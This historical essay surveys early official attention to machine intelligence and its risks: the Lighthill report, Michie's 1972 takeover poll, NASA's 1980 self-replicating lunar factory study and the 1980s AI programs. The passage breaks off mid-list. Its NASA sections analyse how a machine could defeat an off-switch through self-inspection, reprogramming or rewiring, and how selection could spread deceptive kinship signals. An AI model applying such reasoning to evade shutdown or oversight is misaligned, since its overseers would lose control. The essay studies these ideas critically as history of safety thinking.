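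- Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, said that B should stand for basic research, whose aim was to find the general principles of intelligent behavior. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, he wrote, and nobody could yet tell how far heuristics would overcome it. He also thought that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories.
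- Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely agreed with Lighthill. He called artificial intelligence a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities and thought it deserved neither a ban nor privileged access to money.
- Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh saw AI's main scientific value in what it could teach about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for the subjects involved.
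- Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans and had mistaken laboratory equipment for the purpose of the research. Robots were to AI what wind tunnels were to the study of flight, a way to test theories.

The survey and replies do not discuss people losing control to superior machines. Longuet-Higgins came closest to a warning. He feared that the spin-off from automation would probably "inflict multiple injuries on human society" if it developed without regard to cognitive science, but he did not say what the injuries would be. Sutherland conceded that no solution was in sight for making a program create its own heuristics. A machine that designs better machines would need that ability, so his reply gave the council little reason to think that an intelligence explosion was close.

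In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage, and Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory opposed him. McCarthy also said that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956.

#### The effect on funding

According to an overview published with the online edition of the report, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. This is the usual account, and it fits the timing of the next attempt at a major British program, which came after a meeting in September 1982.

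It is harder to show how much of the decline Lighthill caused. He made no costed recommendations and supported two of his three categories, so some researchers could have continued under another label, and research did continue. Sutherland, who defended the field, had advised against immediately spending a large sum such as £1,000,000, because Britain had too few first-class researchers. The council left Lighthill's comments on particular British groups out of the published version, so it can't establish what he told officials about Edinburgh. The report probably gave a doubtful council a respectable reason to spend less, but it was not the only source of the doubts.

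### Michie's poll on human-level machines

The council could learn what AI researchers expected from Michie's *Nature* article, published in February 1973. It included a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, with their predicted dates shown in a graph. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, describes the answers in its summary *Michie Survey* as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years for a computer with adult human intelligence. According to Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, 63 people answered this question and the median was 50 years.

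Fifty years from 1972 is 2022, so the typical respondent agreed with Lighthill that human-level machines would not arrive in the twentieth century. But Lighthill's limit on looking ahead excluded the period in which most respondents expected them.

The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. Michie reported the results without percentages. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought that success in machine intelligence would enrich human culture rather than cause it to wither. Some of them may still have considered the risk of a takeover substantial.

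These figures need some caution because Michie did not explain how the pollsters chose the 67 people or how many answered the question about takeover. AI Impacts could not establish whether he ran the poll himself. "Substantial" could also mean a one-in-ten chance to one person and an even chance to another. Even so, nearly half of those who replied considered takeover more than a negligible risk, and the respondents were people in or near the field, not its critics.

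In June 1972, a month before Lighthill finished his survey, Michie brought some colleagues together to discuss the dangers. Ten men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. McCarthy and Robert Taylor attended. Taylor had run ARPA's computing office in the late 1960s and had since moved to Xerox. Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine was on the reading list. The meeting doesn't count as government engagement because the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, paid for it.

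In his *Nature* article, Michie described the group's concern that cities might come to depend on computer networks for power, traffic, banking and policing until nobody could fully understand or control the systems. Possible countermeasures included auditing computer programs and researching software that could explain how other software worked. A research council could have funded both with ordinary grants, without waiting for a superintelligent machine to exist.

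The group nevertheless put off action until machines were more capable. The participants claimed that 1972 was too early to speculate. Powell considers this disingenuous, because they were already making predictions, and she attributes the claim partly to threats to their funding. The auditing proposals show that they had some idea of where to begin, which weakens the more charitable reading that they could foresee a problem without knowing enough to solve it.

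AI researchers were worried about money. In his printed reply to Lighthill, written for the council that funded his field, Michie promised considerable economic benefit to the country, listed what AI had contributed to programming, and asked for an American computer. The reply contains nothing about machines taking over or escaping human control.

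## NASA studies thinking and self-copying machines, 1977 to 1982

Between 1977 and 1982, NASA commissioned two studies of machine intelligence. The first was about how NASA could catch up with modern computer science. The second designed a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself, and also considered whether people would always be able to switch such machines off.

### The Sagan group

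In 1977 Stanley Sadin, a program manager at NASA headquarters, suspected that the agency was missing recent advances in computing. He asked Ewald Heer of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to organize a study group, with the astronomer Carl Sagan as chairman. Its 19 members included Marvin Minsky, Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University, and Patrick Winston, by then the director of MIT's AI laboratory. The group met between June 1977 and December 1978 and worked about 2,500 hours in total, a little more than one person works in a year.

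NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979), the group's executive summary, concentrates on getting more out of each mission for less money. Spacecraft were returning more data than scientists could easily sift through. A probe in trouble in the outer solar system might wait hours for instructions, so it had to handle emergencies itself. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had estimated that serious use of machine intelligence could save NASA $1.5 billion a year by 2000, but the group warned that different assumptions would make the saving several times smaller or larger.

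The group also saw uses on Earth. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the plant's operator recruited short people, known as "jumpers", to work briefly in highly radioactive spaces. The group thought small robots should do such jobs instead.

Freitas and Merkle report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the group found NASA was 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge of computer science and that its use of the field was "conservative and unimaginative". The group wanted NASA to take a more active role in computer research, with a major long-term commitment and central coordination.

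The group's four stated objectives were to find uses for machine intelligence, estimate the benefits, recommend research programs, and improve communication between NASA and universities. None concerned risk. The full report, NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980), has a part on social impact, with headings on alienation, unemployment, and the effect on resources and the environment. These are common worries about automation, and no heading refers to machines that surpass people or escape their control. The report is long and reprints five papers by AI researchers, so it may still mention the subject elsewhere.

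The executive summary forecasts that spacecraft would take over more and more of the elementary decisions and leave the high-level ones to people.

### Frosch puts self-replication on the agenda

In June 1979 NASA's advisory council held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to encourage bolder thinking. One working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery from Earth. This would take 6,000 years if the machines made only solar cells, but less than 20 if they also built copies of themselves.

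Robert Frosch, NASA's administrator, spent most of the workshop with this group. In a speech in San Francisco that September, he argued that self-replicating machines would make exploring and using the solar system affordable. He thought NASA could develop them in a decade or so. *Omni* magazine reported that the speech embarrassed some NASA officials, who said privately that the agency had no detailed plan for such robots.

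NASA then funded a ten-week study with the American Society for Engineering Education. It ran from June 23 to August 29, 1980, at the University of Santa Clara in California. The work took about 10,000 hours and cost less than $1 million. Freitas (1981), in *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study On Advanced Automation*, counts 18 educators and 15 NASA engineers as participants. Freitas and Merkle's later figure of 65 participants probably includes visiting lecturers and advisers.

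The study's leaders had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating machines because the topic was too controversial. According to Freitas and Merkle, Frosch arrived in the third week and insisted that someone address it. Four participants then formed their own team, led by Richard Laing of the University of Michigan. The other members were Rodger Cliff and Georg von Tiesenhausen of NASA and Robert Freitas, who worked for a small California space organization. Freitas is describing his own team, so he may overstate its role.

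*Advanced automation for space missions*, a journal article on the study, lists the team's lunar factory alongside three other projects: a system for observing Earth, an autonomous probe that would have explored Saturn's moon Titan, and a more conventional space factory. NASA's *Space Exploration*, the chapter on the Titan mission, sets the goal of full autonomy with an option for people to intervene. It also notes that intervention would become harder as probes traveled farther, so more distant missions would need more intelligent machines.

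The summer study counts as commissioning a study on the scale of engagement. It had unusually senior support, since Frosch, the head of the agency, had asked for work on self-replication. However, his case for the factory was economic, and the discussion of control came from the team.

### The lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the study's proceedings, describes the team's design. Rockets would deliver a "seed" of 100 tons to the Moon, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed there. Robots would pave a circular floor 120 meters across with melted lunar soil and put up a canopy of solar cells. Mining robots would dig up more soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would make parts and assemble them. The team expected a seed to make 100 tons of its own components in a working year, enough for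 a complete copy.

Unpacking the seed takes the first working year. If every factory then builds one copy of itself each year, the number of factories doubles annually:

N = 2^(T − 1)

T is the number of working years since landing and N is the number of factories. Each factory produces 100 tons a year, so total output is 100 × N tons a year. After ten working years there are 2^9, or 512, factories, which together produce 51,200 tons a year.

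The factories can grow faster by cooperating on one copy at a time, because each new factory starts helping sooner. Ten factories working together, for example, finish a copy in a tenth of a year. The team gave this formula:

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

Once there are many factories, their number grows about 2.7 times a year under this formula. The team's figures include:

| Working years | Calendar years | Factories, each building its own copy | Output (tons a year) | Factories, all cooperating | Output (tons a year) |
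|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 1,600 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1,236,700 |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 13,107,200 | 36,865,517 | 3,686,551,700 |

According to the proceedings, output in the cooperative case could reach about a million tons a year "in just 10 years". These are working years, each of which lasts two calendar years because the design has no power during the long lunar night, so reaching that output would take 20 calendar years.

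The formulas also contain two mistakes. The text gives output as 100 × log₂N, which would be only 900 tons a year for 512 factories, and Freitas and Zachary (1981) repeat the error in a separate paper on the design. The table correctly uses 100 × N. The cooperative formula gives a time about a year too short, because it allows half a year to build the second factory when there is only one factory to do the work. Neither mistake changes the general result that a small seed could outgrow any ordinary factory within decades.

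This kind of growth also gives little warning. The team estimated that about three billion seed factories would cover the Moon. With simple doubling and enough materials, reaching that number would take about 33 working years, and half the surface would still be empty one year before the end.

#### Could a factory make all its own parts?

A factory can copy itself fully only if it can make everything it contains, a condition the team called closure. Adding a machine to make a missing part may create a need for further parts. If each part requires, on average, half a new part, a design that starts with 1,000 parts needs another 500, then 250, and so on, for a total of about 2,000. If the average is one or more, the number of parts grows without limit.

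The team thought full closure was possible but expensive. To go from 90 to 100 percent closure, a factory would have to process ten to a thousand times as much raw material. Importing the last 5 or 10 percent from Earth, such as computer chips and ball bearings, might be cheaper. The team called these imports "vitamin parts" and presented them as a way to save money. They would also have been a means of control, because a factory that couldn't make its own chips would stop reproducing if deliveries stopped.

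### Machines as adversaries

In a section of the proceedings on human evolution, the team wrote that artificial intelligences could conceivably become adversaries "whether they reproduce or not", and that self-replicating systems might become a threat however intelligent they were. The team expected advanced forms of both within several decades and considered the dangers a practical question.

These dangers are worth separating because they need different remedies. A simple machine that copies itself could use up materials or fill its surroundings with waste. A limit on copying would prevent this, but it would not stop a single machine from outwitting its operators.

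The team also warned that an obedient machine could cause harm without being hostile. People want machines to do what is good for them, even when they have forgotten to specify what "good" means or don't know how to define it. The team compared computers of the time to a literal-minded idiot at the controls of a bulldozer who, when told to drive into the parking lot, does so even if it is full of cars.

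#### Asimov's laws

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had proposed three laws for robots. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two. The team thought the laws were an excellent statement of what people need but did not explain how to achieve it.

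To make the laws more concrete, the team listed four conditions that a robot would have to meet:

- It may not injure a human being.
- It must use common sense.
- It must be intelligent.
- It must be conscious.

The team argued that such a robot would hurt someone only if neither it nor its makers had foreseen the possibility, and that it would never make the same kind of mistake again.

But the opening condition repeats part of Asimov's First Law, so the team was no closer to explaining how to build such a robot. Common sense and intelligence, which a human poisoner also needs, would help a robot recognize harm but give it no reason to avoid causing it.

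The team admitted that people had only rudimentary knowledge of common sense, intelligence and consciousness, and cited Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine. It feared that these qualities might arise spontaneously as computers grew more complex. The team warned that the result could be catastrophic for humanity if a machine became conscious before it met the other conditions, and said AI researchers should make sure it met those first.

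This is an early argument for making machines safe before making them more advanced, but consciousness seems the wrong threshold. A highly intelligent machine with no rule against injuring people would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious. The team's reasoning also supports making machines harmless before making them intelligent.

### Why hard-wired goals might not hold

An engineer might try to build a rule into a machine permanently. The team considered several ways of doing this and found a weakness in each:

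- Rules in software. A machine that can survive and reproduce in an unpredictable environment must probably be able to change its own programs. It could therefore "program around" the rules.
- Rules in hardware that the machine can only read. Clever software can get around such hardware in a large system. A self-replicating machine must also be good at physical work and may understand its own components well enough to repair them, so it could rewire itself.
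- Rules spread throughout the machine, in the hope that it can't understand so much of itself at once. The team thought this might be no use.
- Rules left out of the machine's stored description of itself. Laing had already designed machines, on paper, that reproduce by inspecting their own structure and need no such description to begin with.

The team concluded that no one could logically rule out intelligent self-replicating machines changing their built-in commandments if they were "desirous of doing so".

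The argument shows that a machine might be able to rewrite its rules, but not that it would have a reason to. If a machine's main goal is to keep people safe, removing that goal would make people less safe, so the machine has a good reason to keep it. The case is different if a rule gets in the way of another goal. A factory with a goal of producing as much aluminum as possible, and a separate rule to stop growing at a certain size, would produce more without the rule.

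The argument works well against adding a few prohibitions to a machine built for something else, but less well against giving the machine the right goal from the start. Even so, the bulldozer example shows how hard it is to specify that goal.

The team ended this part by saying that people could teach machines right and wrong, along with the reasons for moral rules, and could probably expect them to follow a given standard more faithfully than humans do. The team offered no evidence for this, and it had just argued that such machines could change their own patterns of behavior.

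### Two ways to stop the factory

The team then wrote more confidently about the fear of a machine population explosion, proposing two cutoffs for the lunar factories.

One was a counter in each factory's construction program. The program would allow a fixed number of copies, mark off each generation, and stop after the last one. In one version of the design, every factory builds three copies and copying stops after three generations, for a total of 40 factories (1 + 3 + 9 + 27).

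The other was a radio signal from Earth, sent over a special channel, that could cut the main power to one factory, a group of factories or all of them at any time. The team pointed out that living things produce energy in every cell, while a factory produces it in a few central places, and concluded that mechanical systems should be "comparatively easy" to control.

This conflicts with what the team had written a page earlier. The counter is part of the program, which the team expected a capable machine to be able to change. The radio signal works only if each factory has a working receiver and a switch that cuts the power. The factory's own robots would build, inspect and repair both, and install them in every copy. They would also build the solar cells, so they could connect a new power supply that bypasses the switch.

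A factory could keep multiplying without outwitting anyone. If one of the 40 factories lost its counter through a copying error, passed on the fault, and kept doubling every working year, it would become 1,024 factories in ten years, all without counters. People on Earth would then depend entirely on the radio signal.

The team wanted the lunar factory to monitor and repair itself, solve unforeseen problems and run for long periods without help. An appendix lists the kinds of machine intelligence that a fully autonomous factory might need, including creativity, hypothesis generation, self-awareness and "survival motives". A factory with these abilities would be the kind of machine that worried the team elsewhere, so it is hard to reconcile the two passages by assuming that the factory would be too simple to defeat its cutoffs.

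#### Predator machines

The team was less confident about small self-replicating machines, weighing 100 to 10,000 kilograms. It thought they might be almost physically impossible to control once they became numerous. It suggested machines that became unable to copy themselves when crowded, reported to a central place for disassembly, or fought each other. It also suggested "predator" machines to take the others apart.

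According to the team, a supply of predators that grows at a steady rate can control a population that grows exponentially, as long as destruction is much faster than replication. This works only if the predators start early enough. Suppose ten predators each destroy 100 machines a year, while the other machines double every year. A population of 1,000 gains 1,000 machines and loses 1,000, so it stays level, but a population of 2,000 gains 2,000 and still loses only 1,000. Even if people added more predators each year, a population with a large enough head start would outgrow them. The team acknowledged that the predators would themselves need careful control.

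### The unpluggability problem

The team wrote that many people take comfort in the thought that they can always pull the plug, and it gave two reasons why doing so might fail.

The first is dependence. The team asked whether Americans could unplug all their computers or shut down the Social Security Administration. Once people have organized their lives around a technology, they can rarely give it up without great harm. The machine does not have to resist being turned off, because turning it off would do its owners too much harm.

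The second is resistance, since an intelligent machine might learn to stop people from unplugging it, much as people learn to defend themselves against other people. As machines became more complex, individuals would understand less and less of how they worked. At some point a machine's analysis might become so deep, and its actions so sophisticated, that they "exceed the abilities of human minds to defeat it". The team therefore called it imperative to study how to keep such machines beneficial, and to do so before the machines came into wide use. It left open whether people should keep ultimate control forever.

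The team made the problem more precise by asking whether anyone could design a shutdown mechanism that outsiders could operate but the machine could not get around by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. It then replaced this with a narrower question: "What is the least sophisticated machine system" that could find and defeat a disabling mechanism inside it?

The new question is better suited to research. No one can examine every possible shutdown mechanism, but engineers can check a particular machine against a list of abilities. The team's list had four, which it credited to Jerry Gravander, one of the study's coordinators:

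- Concept formation. The machine can invent new categories, so it can arrive at the idea of an off-switch that nobody has described to it.
- Self-inspection. It can examine its own structure and find the switch.
- Automatic programming. It can write new programs for itself, including one that gets around the switch.
- Reconfiguration. It can change its own hardware, which matters most if the switch is a physical part.

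The team believed a machine lacking any one of these probably could not prevent its own deactivation. The team called the question of whether all four were enough "an urgent subject for further research".

#### Does the list hold up?

The list covers a machine that takes itself apart to remove a switch, but a machine could also persuade its operator not to press the button. Or it could block the radio signal from outside, which requires no knowledge of its own insides. The four abilities therefore seem to be requirements for only one method of avoiding shutdown.

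The list also leaves out motive. A machine with all four abilities might do nothing about its off-switch if none of its goals favored staying on. The team touched on this when it wrote that very advanced machines might need "primitive survival instincts" to work alone. An explicit instinct may not be necessary. A goal of producing aluminum, for example, already favors staying on, because a factory produces no aluminum while it is off.

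Still, the list could have guided practical work. A lunar factory needs self-inspection and reconfiguration to repair itself and build copies. Its designers could have tried to keep automatic programming or concept formation on Earth, but this would have made the factory less autonomous, and the team had chosen full autonomy partly because it was more challenging.

### Selection for deceptive machines

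The team borrowed another argument from evolutionary biology. Machines that reproduce would pass on their programs as animals pass on genes. If the programs vary, those that lead to more copies will become more common, whatever the designers intended.

A simple case is a machine that spends all its time copying itself instead of doing useful work. If the number of ordinary machines doubles every year and the number of these variants triples, then starting with one of each, there would be 1,024 ordinary machines and 59,049 variants after ten years, with the variants making up about 98 percent of the total.

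The team built a longer chain of reasoning on the same principle:

1. Some machines happen to help machines like themselves and to ignore or dismantle others. They leave more copies, so this behavior spreads.
2. It becomes risky for a machine to let others inspect it closely, since they may dismantle it if it turns out to be unrelated. Machines begin to rely on signals of kinship instead.
3. A machine that gives the signal without being related receives repairs, materials and energy that it has not earned. It uses them to make more copies, so false signals spread.
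4. Machines that can detect the false signals then have an advantage, and detection spreads in turn.

This kind of deception requires no intent. The false signal spreads because machines that give it reproduce more. The team added that cooperation between unrelated machines could evolve in a similar way if they lived long, stayed in contact and depended on each other. It also suggested that if machines ever became this sophisticated, people might have no right to command them and should quietly set them free.

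The weak point is time, because natural selection needs many generations as well as variation. Factories that double once a working year would go through only nine generations in the 20 calendar years of the team's plan, and engineers could check each copy of the program for errors, so complex signaling is unlikely to develop by chance. However, the team expected offspring to differ from their parents as they adapted to new surroundings, and a simple fault such as a missing counter could spread within a few generations.

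This argument also weakens the list of four abilities. No individual machine has to discover its off-switch if the machines with defective switches are the ones that survive a shutdown and reproduce. A whole population could become impossible to unplug even if none of its members understood why.

### How seriously the team took superintelligence

In the appendix, the team came close to the idea of superintelligence. It asked whether machines might advance until people could no longer understand what they were doing, and whether "their" interests would then diverge from ours. It speculated that the machines might replace people, or keep them happy by giving them the information they asked for while mostly doing something else.

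The team also quoted a writer named Wesley, who predicted in 1974 that machines would make carbon-based life extinct, and called his prediction unduly pessimistic. It had just compared the processing rates of brains, at about 10^10 bits per second per kilogram, and silicon chips, at 10^16 to 10^22. These figures measure raw speed, not intelligence, so they support neither Wesley's prediction nor the team's more hopeful view. The team thought people might dominate the machines, be dominated by them, live alongside them or merge with them, and found merging the most exciting possibility.

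The team had little time to study these questions and described its discussion as a blueprint for further study. It therefore matters which of the questions made it into the proceedings' recommendations to NASA.

### What became of the call for research

*Realization*, the section of the proceedings on how to build the factory, contains two statements of work, which would define contractors' tasks. One covers studies of the lunar mission, the other covers a laboratory demonstration, and neither includes a task on keeping control.

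In the demonstration, a robot would build a second robot from ready-made parts, copy its software onto a diskette, insert the diskette and press the start button. The second robot would then build a third. The team estimated that this would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million. The 17 steps did not include a test of the off-switch, although one could easily have been added. The team wanted the robots to be able to take each other apart, but only so that NASA could repeat the demonstration.

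The same section has a sample invitation for research proposals with 24 topics. Three of them left some room for the subject:

- command and control of large systems
- "consciousness, goal-directed behavior, and free will" in large systems
- the social, philosophical and legal implications of the factory

A researcher could have proposed work on unpluggability under any of these, but none mentions it, and a reviewer could have filled all three with other projects.

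The team made five formal recommendations in *Conclusions and Recommendations*. Four were for NASA to develop, research, build or plan self-replicating factories. The fifth was for more studies of the social, political, military and economic consequences, and of unresolved issues in the appendix. The appendix includes the question of diverging interests but does not repeat the unpluggability problem. An official who read only the recommendations would not have learned that the team had called any issue of control imperative or urgent.

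NASA's *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a separate part of the study, was meant to tell the agency what to develop. It names six classes of technology as most important and urgent: information systems with a model of the world, learning and hypothesis formation, communication between people and machines, space manufacturing, robots and remote manipulators, and computer science. Keeping control of advanced machines is not among them, but hypothesis formation is close to concept formation, which is on the team's own list of dangerous abilities.

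The abstract of *Advanced automation for space missions* covers the four missions and the technologies they would need. Freitas's 1981 abstract mentions "enormously beneficial capabilities at affordable cost". Neither abstract mentions control, though an abstract includes only what its author considered most important.

### What NASA funded afterwards

Frosch left NASA with the change of administration in 1981, and the new leadership did not fund the team's plan. Von Tiesenhausen submitted an official proposal for another study of replicating systems, but according to Freitas and Merkle, it seems to have led to nothing. Charles Rosen, who had founded the robotics group at the Stanford Research Institute, tried to interest the National Science Foundation but failed. In June 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he knew of no one working seriously on the subject.

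Some NASA engineers also resisted the idea. James Burke of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried repeatedly to set up a prize for the first autonomous self-replicating system. A colleague, George Friedman, recalled that the head of the laboratory's robotics work told him self-replication was too difficult, would take too long and was not necessary for NASA's missions.

These objections concerned only the factory. The team had written that artificial intelligence might become an adversary even if it never reproduced, so NASA could have dropped the factory and still studied how to shut such a machine off. There is no known record that it did. Team members continued to publish on replicating systems, and their work inspired at least one science fiction novel and a similar Japanese plan for a lunar factory.

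NASA returned to self-replication on a small scale through its Institute for Advanced Concepts, which funded studies of distant possibilities from 1998 to 2007. In 2003 and 2004, Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University studied an architecture for self-replicating lunar factories, and Tihamer Toth-Fejel of General Dynamics modeled replicating machines made of standard modules. These were first-phase awards, usually $75,000 or less for about six months of work, while the cheapest version of the 1980 demonstration would have cost more than 60 times that amount.

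The off-switch came up again much later in discussions of self-replicating space probes. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* argues in its full title that people should work out how to turn such machines off before building them. The team had given NASA similar advice in 1982.

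## The large AI programs of the 1980s

Soon after NASA set the lunar factory aside, other agencies began to spend heavily on AI. Japan started a ten-year project in 1982, and Britain and the United States responded with their own programs in 1983. Their planners used "machine intelligence" to mean a set of useful abilities, such as recognizing speech, interpreting pictures and reasoning like a specialist.

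Much of the enthusiasm came from the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules. *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Gevarter, 1984) gives an example from the space shuttle: if the power supply fails, a working spare is available, and the cause of the failure has gone, then switch to the spare. A separate part of the program looks for a rule whose conditions are true, applies it, and looks again, because the new situation may satisfy other rules. The computer maker DEC reported that an expert system for configuring its machines was saving about $20 million a year. Researchers had built about a hundred demonstration systems by then, but only a few were in regular commercial use.

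### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted a "fifth generation" of computers, to follow those built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. Gevarter put the cost at half a billion dollars. Users would talk to the machine or show it pictures, and it would draw on some 20,000 rules and 100 million items of data to solve their problems.

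The designers measured the machine's speed in logical inferences, which are single steps of deduction. For example, from "every pump of this type needs a valve" and "this is a pump of this type", the machine infers that the pump needs a valve. The target was a billion inferences a second, using many processors in parallel. The Japanese were considering basing the machine on Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof.

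That speed would not have made the machine superintelligent, because faster hardware does little to overcome the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described. The project still needed good rules to narrow the search, as earlier programs had.

None of the aims in Gevarter's summary goes beyond human ability, but a short American summary is weak evidence of what the Japanese planners discussed among themselves. The project ended in 1992. It produced working parallel computers for logic programming, but these had little commercial success because ordinary machines had become much faster.

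### Britain's Alvey program

Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who chaired the committee that proposed it. The government accepted the plan in April 1983. According to Hansard (1983), the record of parliamentary debates, the central purpose was to prepare products, processes and services that could compete with the rest of the world. The program's four parts were software engineering, densely packed chips, communication between people and machines, and "intelligent knowledge based systems", which covered much of AI.

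Alvey had a budget of about £350 million over five years, including £200 million of public money. The trade and defense ministries and the Science and Engineering Research Council ran it together, a minister said in Hansard (1988). The council had succeeded the body that commissioned the Lighthill report.

Some members of the House of Lords were alarmed by the new technology. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1984), one speaker said that colleagues feared "this particular industrial revolution". He argued that Britain had to inform itself to compete.

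The consultant Erik Arnold evaluated the knowledge-based part of Alvey and judged it a big success because it had revived British AI, according to a summary in *Contemporary Cybernetics*. The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) examined whether the whole program was value for money. By then a committee wanted to build on the results with a much larger successor, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*, but the government did not fund one on that scale.

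These records show what ministers wanted from Alvey and how officials judged it, but are too limited to establish whether anyone involved raised the possibility of superhuman machines.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing program

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the founding plan of the American program, is much more detailed. The agency chose three military applications:

- An autonomous land vehicle that could plan a route, cross up to 50 kilometers of country at speeds of up to 60 kilometers an hour, and report what it found.
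- A "pilot's associate" that would take over routine work in the cockpit, warn of faults and learn the habits of a particular pilot.
- A battle management system for an aircraft carrier group. It would estimate what the enemy intended, simulate possible responses and explain their merits to the commander, who would choose one.

DARPA expected these applications to "pull" the technology along. The vehicle, for example, needed a vision program, which needed a faster computer, which needed better chips. A university's experimental robot took 15 minutes to analyze the scene for each meter it moved along a corridor. A vehicle traveling at 60 kilometers an hour covers a meter in 0.06 seconds, so the same analysis would have had to run 15,000 times faster. Open country is also harder to interpret than a corridor.

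DARPA budgeted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986. More than half was for the underlying technology and about a sixth for the military applications. The plan estimates the cost of the first five years at $600 million in the summary and $500 million in the chapter on management. DARPA spent over $1 billion from 1983 to 1993, according to the defense website War on the Rocks.

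#### How DARPA won the money

*Strategic Computing* (Roland 2002), a history of the DARPA program, finds that fear of Japan did most to persuade Congress to fund it. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading researcher on expert systems, told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could meet the Japanese challenge. A senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

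DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and the head of its computing office, Robert Kahn, had visited Japan and thought its researchers were far behind. Cooper later admitted that he had nevertheless used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. President Reagan signed the appropriation on December 8, 1983.

The debate that Roland describes was about which country would build reasoning machines first. If such machines were inevitable, as Feigenbaum claimed, Congress could also have asked what would happen when they reasoned better than people.

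### What the plan contains on autonomy and control

The seven chapters of DARPA's plan do not mention machines more intelligent than people or machines escaping human control. Their highest general standard is human performance at particular tasks. DARPA wrote that expert systems already matched capable people at analyzing situations, but it compared the vehicle's planned vision and movement to those of "lower animals".

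Autonomy, by contrast, is one of the plan's main goals. DARPA wanted machines to perform complex tasks "with little human intervention, or even with complete autonomy", including attack missions. People would then have more time to set objectives and make the most important judgments. Licklider had proposed a similar division of labor in 1960, though he expected it to be temporary.

The plan does record one worry about control. Military commanders were concerned about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules for using force might change quickly. DARPA treated this as a reason to build more adaptable machines. It also expected defense against nuclear missiles to require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, because there would be so little time to react.

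Two technical ideas in the plan also relate to later arguments about superintelligence. The battle management system would modify its own rules after each phase of a battle, and pilots' associates would automatically exchange some of what they had learned. The chapters do not explain who would check these changes. DARPA also wanted to use advanced computers to design new computers, which is a small part of the process Good described. Human engineers would still design them, so the plan gave no reason to expect the process to accelerate on its own.

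DARPA planned to measure only performance. For example, testers would compare computers on standard problems and measure how well pilots fought with and without their computer associates. The evaluation section includes no test of whether an operator could stop or override a machine. NASA's lunar factory team had also omitted such a test from its proposed demonstration.

### The overview written for NASA

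William Gevarter wrote his overview at the National Bureau of Standards, with sponsorship from NASA headquarters. His chapter on the history of AI includes a forecast, quoted from the Lighthill report, that machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence by 2000. Gevarter used it as an example of a forecast that repeated the excessive optimism of the 1950s.

In his chapter on the future, he expects machines to reach "human-level expertise" and describes machine learning as the possible "real breakthrough". He predicts that computers will learn throughout their lifetimes and that the effects on work will be revolutionary by the end of the century. The chapter does not discuss what might happen if machines passed the human level, or how people would keep control of them. The main social question he raises is how to adapt to an abundance of goods and leisure.

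Gevarter advised NASA to be cautious about autonomy. Expert systems sometimes gave wrong answers or none, and they failed more abruptly than people because they had no deeper knowledge to fall back on. He therefore thought the AI of the time was better suited to assisting people than to working alone.

Gevarter's list of possible applications also includes "concept generation" and "automatic programming". NASA's lunar factory team had named four abilities that a machine would need to defeat its off-switch, and two of them were almost the same as these. Gevarter listed them as products to develop and included no warning in the list.

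### The dispute over reliability

The main public argument about safety was over whether military software would work. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that computer scientists founded in California in the early 1980s, opposed Strategic Computing. It argued that nobody could trust complex software to act correctly in the confusion of war, and that relying on it was most dangerous where it could affect nuclear decisions.

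The dispute grew with the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's proposed defense against nuclear missiles. David Parnas, who had often consulted on American defense projects, resigned from an official panel on the system's computing in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why the software would not be trustworthy. His *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* set out the best-known technical objections. Jon Jacky reported on a debate about the same subject for CPSR's newsletter and later included the article in his collection *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

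Augarten (1986), in *Can Computers Be Fail-Safe?*, gave readers of PC Magazine a popular version of the argument. It has three main steps:

1. Very large programs contain mistakes. Star Wars would need about ten million lines of code, and a mistake can stay hidden until an unusual event sets it off.
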